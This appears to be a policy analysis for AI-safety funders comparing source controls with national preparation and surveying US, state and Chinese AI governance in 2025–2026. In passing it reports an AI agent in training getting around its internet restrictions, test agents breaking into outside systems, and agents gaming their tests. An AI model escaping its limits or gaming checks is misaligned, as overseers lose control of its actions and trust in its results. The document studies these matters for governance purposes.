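The control postpones the period of danger without shortening it if a country waits to prepare. For a country that starts preparing at once, the first five months of delay are very valuable, and the next five add only a margin for error. A funder considering a campaign for longer controls should therefore find out which countries would use the time, and may need to pay some of them to start.

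Forecasts matter because many of the measures Toner lists, such as universal flu vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and a large training effort for operators of critical infrastructure, would take far longer than the present lag. Toner also accepts that her strategy could fail if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived together. She limits the argument to misuse because she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

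### Leicht's programme for middle powers

Leicht's call for safety advocates in middle powers to turn to national interests comes with a programme of work.

Leicht would start with resilience to misuse, because criminals will be drawn to rich populations whose governments have paid less attention to AI than the American government has. A worried American government might regulate models, but he thinks European governments can't do that effectively and would have to pay for defences instead. He also wants them to speed up defensive technology, and sees European and East Asian rearmament as an opportunity to fund it.

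India's reaction to Mythos Preview gives him some support. The finance minister called a meeting about the threat to banks in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. She told the banks' association to set up a joint system for responding to attacks and told banks to engage the best security specialists available. The government then asked Anthropic for access to the model. So a clear threat can prompt a large government to act within weeks. But in India, news of the model was enough to prompt action, so advocates may achieve more in countries where no minister called a meeting, or by checking a year later whether the banks did what the minister asked.

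The other half of the programme is national AI strategy, partly because middle powers could lose jobs and tax revenue to AI companies abroad. Leicht also fears that countries that fall behind could start conflicts or, if they make essential parts for chips, cut off supplies to try to halt AI development. He wants advocates to help their governments plan for these pressures, even if those governments then take less interest in regulating frontier models.

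He recommends that funders support new organisations rather than force every existing one to change direction, and that they offer calls for proposals and mentoring schemes for people who want to help their home countries. Resilience work is safer to fund than strategy work, because better hospital security lowers the risk of mass harm under almost any forecast. A good national strategy might lead a government to buy more AI, build data centres or bargain harder with Washington, and only some of those choices would make anyone safer. A funder concerned only with catastrophe should ask a strategy group which government decision it hopes to change and how that would lower the risk.

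### Weak defences, scattered spending and denied tools

Defence may not keep up with attack in biology. A software maker can send the same repair to every user at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, says one drawback of a world with many strong powers is that it would be harder to prevent harm from technologies that favour the attacker, such as bioweapons. This is also a reason to keep controls on biological abilities for longer than controls on hacking. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing virology from a model would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease.

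Biological preparation also has to cover more of the world than cyber preparation to work. Ten countries that improve their hospitals' cyber defences are safer whatever other countries do, but if only those ten require DNA screening, an attacker can order from an eleventh and cause an outbreak that may reach all of them. Money for screening should therefore be spent where DNA is made, which may mean a few countries with large suppliers, some of them frontier states.

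Another objection is that preparation spreads money thinly. At an assumed $5 million per country, a basic cyber programme in 100 countries would cost $500 million, while a single rule for American developers would protect people in all of them. This objection holds when the rule works and attackers cannot get capable AI elsewhere. It is weaker when many countries use the same software, because one fix by the software's maker can help them all. A funder can also pay for a small team that persuades a ministry to spend its own money, as Leicht hopes to do.

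Source control can also take away tools that defenders need. ENISA's loss of access is the clearest case so far, because the order cut off a public agency whose job is to protect European networks. According to Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, middle powers that want access to guarded models must show that they can run secure data centres, enforce export laws and protect model weights. A funder could help a national cyber agency meet those conditions, and advocates in Washington could ask for a standing exemption in export orders for vetted foreign defenders. The advocacy would cost very little compared with a national training programme.

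Denying middle powers access to frontier AI may undermine the controls themselves. Forethought advises these countries to help the United States in return for access, but to be ready to turn to China if Washington refuses. At the extreme, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought admits that this is far from mainstream opinion. But if a government carried out the threat, an order meant to keep dangerous AI from China would have helped Chinese companies train more of it.

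### Three questions for each capability

AI is too broad a category for choosing between control and preparation. The choice is easier for one capability at a time, and it depends on how many suppliers have the capability, how fast it will spread, and whether a defence exists that recipient states could put in place.

| Capability | Suppliers | Speed of spread | Defence in recipient states | Better use of the next dollar |
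|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model beyond today's frontier | A few developers, who depend on a few chipmakers | Months before others reach the same level | Hardly any during training | Source control |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | A few developers, with open-weight models behind them | About four to seven months | Patching, monitoring, backups | Preparation, with staged release while it still gives defenders a lead |
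| Advice on making a dangerous virus | Several developers | Probably months | DNA screening and disease detection, with vaccines arriving later | Source control and DNA screening together |
| Writing convincing scam emails | Very many | Already widespread | Staff training, payment checks | Preparation |

Source control is most valuable when few suppliers have a capability, the capability spreads slowly and no good defence exists. Preparation is better when many suppliers have the capability and a defence is ready to install. The hardest case is a capability that spreads fast and has no defence. A funder can then pay for whatever delay is possible and for research into a defence, but buying equipment for clinics would be premature because nobody knows what the clinics need.

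The answers go out of date, sometimes before a grant takes effect. In June 2026 Anthropic expected other companies to release models like Mythos within six to 12 months, without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, a project approved in December 2026 to prolong restrictions on such models has until mid-2027 at the latest, so a project that needs a year to show results will be too late. The same money could still help a hospital patch the flaws that Mythos has found.

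## Judge what extra effort can change in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, so American rules could affect a large share of the risk, but another dollar spent in the United States may not change anything. If fifty people already lobby for a bill that the president will veto, a fifty-first probably adds nothing, even if the bill is important. The record of 2025 and 2026 gives funders some idea of which decisions outsiders can still affect.

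### The federal executive

President Trump's administration began by trying to limit AI regulation. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with rules deemed "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

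Oversight increased as models became better at hacking. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for government review of frontier models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). Officials met the large developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules. The government was keeping those rules private, which smaller developers were unhappy about (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). While the rules stay private, outside advocates can do little to improve them.

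On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, including for unauthorised hacking
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee to oversee all of this and receive the reports

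The first promise covers training, so it could apply to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But the accord is voluntary. It sets up no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company can choose an undemanding auditor. The text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

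In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. In response to an incident involving Anthropic and government systems, the force announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The force must also write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around the start of February 2027, and is supposed to consult public interest groups.

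Incidents are the most likely cause of the reporting mandate. Advocates may have had more influence on the accord's contents, because state laws and a bill in Congress already included outside audits and incident reports. A funder could look for earlier drafts or ask officials where the wording came from. Similar wording alone is weak evidence of advocates' influence, since the companies already had internal safety teams and could have proposed most of the accord themselves.

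Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), so a grant to persuade his administration to slow training is unlikely to succeed. Helping officials decide what an incident report must contain is a more promising use of a grant, because the administration already wants the reports.

### Congress

The clearest result in Congress came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The companies that wanted the ban have since tried to get a narrower version, known as federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones.

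Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years in a June 2026 draft. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, the act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

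On 19 November, Trahan announced a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so the federal law would set a minimum. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She has not released the bill's full text.

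The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. If an override is out of reach:

chance of a law = chance the House passes it × chance the Senate then does × chance the president then signs

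Suppose, using invented figures, that the bill has a 0.9 chance of passing the House, a 0.4 chance of passing the Senate and a 0.4 chance of being signed by the president. Its overall chance is then about 14 per cent. A grant that raises the Senate's chance by 0.05 adds 1.8 percentage points, while the same gain in the House adds only 0.8. If the president's chance of signing is only 0.05, the Senate grant adds about 0.2 points. The value of either grant therefore depends heavily on whether Trump would put the accord's promises into law, and a funder should ask Republican staff about that before paying for more work with House Democrats.

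Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because opponents need to win at only one stage. This helped safety advocates when they opposed a ban on state AI laws. But the House majority that takes over in January is unlikely to pass a broad ban, so another dollar spent on stopping one probably achieves less than it did in 2025.

Members of Congress will still need technical help. More than two dozen representatives from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus intends to rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence, so a few independent engineers could be useful to it, especially when the company involved is also the main source of information.

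### State legislatures

States have passed the binding rules that Congress has not. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Since January 2026, frontier developers have had to:

- publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others
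- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days
- if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, publish and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments

The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But each company writes its own plan, so it is easier to catch a company that ignores its plan than one whose plan is weak.

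SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI systems for safety risks. The bill changed a great deal before it passed. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm from AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). As it stood in January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

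The evidence of outside influence is better for SB 813 than for almost any other American measure. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists an outside organisation, Fathom, as the bill's source. The bill existed more than a year before the agent incidents of July 2026, so they can't have prompted it, though they may have helped it pass. The Assembly approved it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, cited that week's news about AI agents when the governor signed it (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Advocates had a bill ready when legislators became worried, and a funder can pay for that kind of preparation.

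Illinois went further with SB 315. Crowell & Moring say Illinois requires safety audits, while other states have concentrated on transparency plans and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the act, later became the main target of the industry's election spending.

Some other states retreated. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. A Republican legislator in Utah withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports but intends to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law even though a technology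 trade group had asked for a veto.

Advocates can still pursue AI safety laws in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November, and the National Governors Association has asked Congress to leave states their authority over consumers, workers and children. But the governors, from both parties, want the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, so they may defend state laws on catastrophic risk less firmly than laws on children's safety.

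Another state transparency law would add little if the same few companies could comply by submitting the plans they already publish for California. Money would do more good if it helped Illinois make its audits rigorous or hired engineers to help California's officials judge incident reports. A state would also add something new by being the first to require auditors to examine unreleased models.

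### Courts and regulators

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make top executives testify. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News, so the September incidents can't have prompted it but may have widened it.

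The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. If a company tells customers that it isolates its test agents but does not, the agency has a fairly clear case. A company that takes a large risk and describes it honestly is harder to pursue. State laws that make developers publish safety plans may therefore help federal enforcement too, because investigators can compare the plans with what the developers do.

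The same agency has worked against state regulation. In July its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power, and the courts have not settled the question. Colorado's retreat shows that a lawsuit can weaken a law before a judge rules, so paying for a state's legal defence can be worthwhile if its attorney general lacks specialists.

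Private and state lawsuits are increasing as well. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They accuse it of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. A win might do little to reduce catastrophic risk, but the case could make useful documents public. Other plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Those suits could make companies reluctant to agree on a joint slowdown, and few people outside law firms are likely to be working on an antitrust exemption for safety agreements.

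### The companies themselves

Companies can change course faster than legislatures, in either direction. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition suggests that competition was the main reason for the change. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a developer revise its own plan. A funder who had spent years obtaining the original promise could not have enforced it.

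OpenAI's pauses seem to have had a different cause. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused more work in September, days after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The timing suggests that OpenAI's own incidents caused both pauses, but by then officials, journalists and customers were also pressing the company. The best comparison would be a developer that faced the same outside pressure but had no incident of its own. If that developer also paused, the pressure mattered; otherwise, incidents are the better explanation.

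Outside groups still helped after the first incident. METR and Redwood Research had investigators whom OpenAI could admit within weeks, and the public learned far more as a result. Philanthropic money had already paid for some of that capacity. A similar grant today can be valuable even if its recipient never persuades a company to do anything, provided the company lets the investigators in.

Pressure from staff probably helped stop a large political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that favours light regulation. He then backed out of giving another $25 million after massive pushback from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The link is fairly strong because the employees objected to a particular donation, which then did not happen, though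 bad publicity could also have played a part.

The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter is harder to credit with a particular change, because executives and employees were both calling for government intervention, as Engadget reports, and the incidents added to the pressure for it. A funder could look for a measure that managers had refused before the letter and accepted afterwards, then ask people on both sides why the managers changed their minds. Outside money could weaken a staff campaign by letting managers dismiss it as the work of a lobby group. Paying for independent legal advice for whistleblowers carries less of that risk.

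### Money on both sides of the midterms

Safety advocates spent slightly more than their main opponents in the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit gives these figures, some of which come from the groups themselves:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
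| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores lost by 35 per cent to 39, although the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him. Leading the Future's higher overall success rate doesn't show that it was more persuasive, since it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

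Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support on policy either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later backed state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law. Wiener and Rutinel are more likely to push for strict rules because they did so before anyone funded their congressional campaigns.

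The opposition will continue, as Leading the Future says it will spend in the 2028 campaign and its network had $34 million shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But public opinion now limits what that money can achieve. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey, 52 per cent wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 per cent did not (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*).

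Advocates for regulation could lose some of this support if the public sees them as part of the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive is a prominent donor to Public First, and news reports often describe both networks as funded by technology money. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, but voters and congressional staff may not notice that restriction. A research group funded by a foundation with no stake in Anthropic can still attract the same suspicion if the foundation's other grantees campaign alongside Public First.

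This matters most where one funder supports a large part of the field. If five groups give a senator the same advice and the senator's staff find that one foundation pays them all, the staff may treat it as advice from one group. Funding a sixth group would then add less than the quality of its work suggests. To reduce this risk, a funder can publish its grants, leave grantees free to disagree, and support organisations, such as churches or unions, that have other income and their own reasons to care about AI.

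### A checklist for a US grant

Suppose a group asks a funder for $500,000 to strengthen the audit requirements in the FRONTIER Act. Before agreeing, the funder should get written answers to four questions.

1. Which decision does the grant target? "Federal AI policy" is too vague. A good answer would name the clause that determines whether auditors may examine unreleased models, the committee that will edit it, and the members whose votes are in doubt.

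2. Who else is working on it? Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill in July, and a business group has since published its own plan for incident reporting and liability. The funder should ask congressional staff, as well as the applicant, which work nobody is doing.

3. What would happen without the grant? Trahan has already said she will add audits of recursive self-improvement, so the applicant can't claim credit for persuading her. Funders' own claims need the same check. Coefficient Giving praised the "counterfactual policy impact" of the Institute for Progress when it hired the think tank's co-founder, but its announcement named no policy that would have turned out differently, and it had been one of the institute's early supporters.

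4. What sign within a year would show that the grant is failing? By December 2027 it might be that no Republican senator has backed the bill, or that the committee's text lets companies decide what auditors see. The funder should agree the sign in advance and say what it will do in response, such as moving the remaining money to audits in Illinois.

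## Judge what outsiders can change in China

Most of the methods that work in the United States are unavailable to foreign funders in China. China has no competitive elections to spend money on, and foreign groups can't campaign for a bill there. Outsiders have influenced Chinese AI policy mainly by giving Chinese experts ideas that they chose to promote at home. A grant is therefore unlikely to change much unless someone in China with access to officials already shares the funder's goal.

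### Who makes the policy

The Communist Party's leaders decide how to weigh safety against growth. In July 2024 a party meeting that sets five-year goals called for a system to supervise AI safety. According to Singer and colleagues, the text did not specify which risks the system should cover. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

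Ministries and regulators turn these priorities into binding rules. The main ones are the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to assess their systems, mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of the answers. The final rules were milder than the draft because the government wanted economic growth after the pandemic lockdowns. Chinese officials therefore have experience making companies check their AI systems, although the checks were designed for censorship, not for hacking or bioweapons.

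Below the ministries, the national standards committee TC260 writes technical guidance on cybersecurity and AI. State-backed laboratories develop tests, and companies decide how to apply them. Academics pass ideas to senior officials, who rely on them for technical advice and news of foreign practice.

| Who | What they decide | Where foreign ideas have entered |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | How safety ranks against growth | Indirectly, through advisers |
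| Ministries and regulators | Binding rules | Little direct evidence |
| TC260 | Technical guidance and standards | Little direct evidence |
| State-backed laboratories | Test methods and risk thresholds | Tests for dangerous abilities, similar to those used abroad |
| Companies | Testing and release of models | Voluntary commitments modelled on an international set |
| Expert advisers | Which ideas reach officials | Joint statements, summits and scientists' meetings |

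Foreigners mostly provided institutions and procedures for China to copy, such as AI safety institutes and company safety frameworks. They did not introduce the concern about AI risk. Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2021, two years before Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, an ethics document from the Ministry of Science and Technology said that AI should always remain under human control. A funder should therefore expect more success with a detailed procedure than with another warning.

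### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association shows how China can adopt a type of institution first created abroad. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the official institute. The government avoided choosing between them by supporting a network of existing bodies, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

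Tsinghua University is at the centre of the network, and the association's phone number and address are there. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had done little work on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry.

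For their study, the researchers drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. They found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The researchers thought the government supported the association largely to gain a place in international discussions. They considered several of its leading experts sincere about catastrophic risk, but could not tell whether those experts would change domestic policy.

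The most visible work since then has come from members under their own names. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework in July 2025, and Tsinghua's Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, moderated a debate at a Hong Kong forum in late 2026 about AI systems that build their successors. This fits the study's prediction that the association would matter mainly by raising its members' standing. A funder can use the association to find the right people, but should direct any project to the institution that would do the work.

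### What Chinese institutions have done at home

TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers the use of AI to help make weapons and the loss of human control over AI, and recommends grading AI systems by risk. The framework is voluntary guidance, but regulators can later turn parts of it into requirements. A third version followed in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes safety discussions and tests models. Because TC260 revises the framework every year, outsiders can regularly suggest a better test or definition through Chinese colleagues, with little effort.

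Other official documents support the same conclusion. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China describes a new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law and a standard for responding to AI emergencies. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about AI's effect on biological risks. The regulator's concerns now clearly extend beyond political content, but a warning doesn't require developers to do anything.

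China still has no comprehensive AI law. The government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Chinese experts have written drafts, and foreign lawyers could help them by explaining how California and the European Union define a serious incident and what went wrong with those definitions. This help would be useful whether or not Beijing trusts Washington, because it concerns China's control of its own companies.

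Chinese companies have signed two sets of voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks setting out the levels of risk at which they would act. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in 2025. In December 2024, an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry released a Chinese version. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

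The evidence that companies made these promises is much stronger than the evidence that they kept them. Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 is one of the clearest examples of a signatory changing a release for safety reasons. Concordia AI also reports that ByteDance has a new safety department, that DeepSeek has worked to stop agents from gaming their tests, and that Moonshot has limited Kimi's use in cyberattacks. These are separate decisions by a few companies, so to judge the whole group, a researcher would have to compare each company's promises with its published tests and check whether a bad result had ever changed a release. A Chinese university could do this cheaply, and the companies would find its results harder to dismiss than a foreign report.

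The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, written with Concordia, sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that stays below the yellow line can go ahead with routine monitoring. One that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and one that crosses a red line should not go ahead. American companies' safety policies work much the same way. The framework's weakness is that each developer chooses whether to use it and interprets its own results.

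Concordia also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a funder should check how much of the rise came from the models rather than from changes in method. Concordia also co-wrote the Shanghai framework and depends on continued interest in AI safety, so its view of Chinese progress needs an outside check.

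Leading Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum supported some safety measures but rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said "development is paramount", as Free Press Journal reports. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, urged mandatory incident reporting and pointed out that strict safety rules had not stopped innovation in aviation. A foreign campaign for a pause would probably fail in Beijing, but help with incident reporting would have supporters there.

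### Scientists' dialogues and track 2 talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on statements about extreme risks. Andrew Yao, one of the main conveners, has received a public letter of praise from Xi, so he is well placed to pass on what he hears. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy itself without human approval.

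These meetings may have affected Chinese policy. The association's launch document, from February 2025, called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds. The Shanghai framework contained both five months later. The timing is consistent with influence from the dialogues, but Chinese officials have long used "red line" for many kinds of limits, including on the loss of farmland. A funder who wants stronger evidence should ask the drafters privately where each threshold came from and look for technical details that first appeared in a dialogue.

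Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts who then inform their governments. Concordia counts 12 such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. One long-standing series involves American think tanks and the Tsinghua centre led by Fu Ying. With so many dialogues, another general one would probably invite many of the same people and take more of their time. Funders would achieve more by paying for an existing group to meet between its main sessions and write something officials could use.

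Technical exchange goes further, because the two sides work on tests together. Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues. A joint exercise might give both teams the same open-weight model and ask whether they reach the same conclusion about its hacking ability. If they don't, they can compare their methods to find out why. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model. But better methods for finding dangerous abilities can also help someone develop them, so the organisers would need to agree beforehand what to leave out.

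### Official talks

The Biden administration pressed China for talks on AI safety, at first without success. According to an account from the American side in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, China's government was unhappy about export controls but later concluded that talks would let it show leadership while giving up little. At the Geneva meeting in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames this mismatch for the lack of meaningful progress.

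The clearest result came that November, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The understanding set a useful precedent, but it did not require either government to stop a known programme and included no way to check compliance.

Direct US-China talks on AI safety stopped for two years after Geneva. They resumed after President Trump visited China in May 2026 and the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip controls.

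Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue had taken place during that round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and promised another exchange by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

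It is unclear whether that exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date. In December, Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have met about the matter at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. That summit ended eight days before the planned date, so the lack of a meeting there doesn't prove that officials cancelled the dialogue. Until either government confirms the exchange, a funder should not count it as a success.

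Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not military limits. The Americans have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, so officers can't yet use the understanding to guide their decisions.

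Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, AI safety gets the attention of very senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could stop the dialogue. The latest American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

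Outsiders can still help with the details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the questions Chinese negotiators hoped to take up, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

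Experts could spend months just defining "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese power company, the American company might need days to discover that its own agents were responsible, while Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack within hours. A track 2 group could run this case as an exercise, then draft a first message acknowledging uncertainty and giving a time for the next message. Both governments could adopt the draft without crediting anyone.

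California may be another route. State senator Jerry McNerney, whose bill on independent AI assessments became law in September, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation might be slow but California could go first. A state can't conduct its own foreign policy, but its experts could publicly compare their test methods with Chinese ones.

### Legal limits and personal risks

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, requires a foreign foundation either to register an office with the police, which requires a Chinese sponsoring body, or to file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. The law bars foreign groups from funding political activities, and bars Chinese organisations from accepting money from a group that has neither registered nor filed. A funder therefore needs a Chinese lawyer and a willing partner before it promises a grant. Paying foreign participants'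 costs and holding meetings in a country such as Singapore may be simpler, but the funder should still take advice before paying for Chinese participants.

American law creates obstacles too. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, so companies need a licence to send the academy American technology covered by export controls. Published research is generally exempt, so discussing papers is safer than sharing unpublished testing software. Singer and colleagues also describe proposed American legislation to restrict AI research with China. Such a law could make a three-year project to build a joint testing team illegal before any testing begins.

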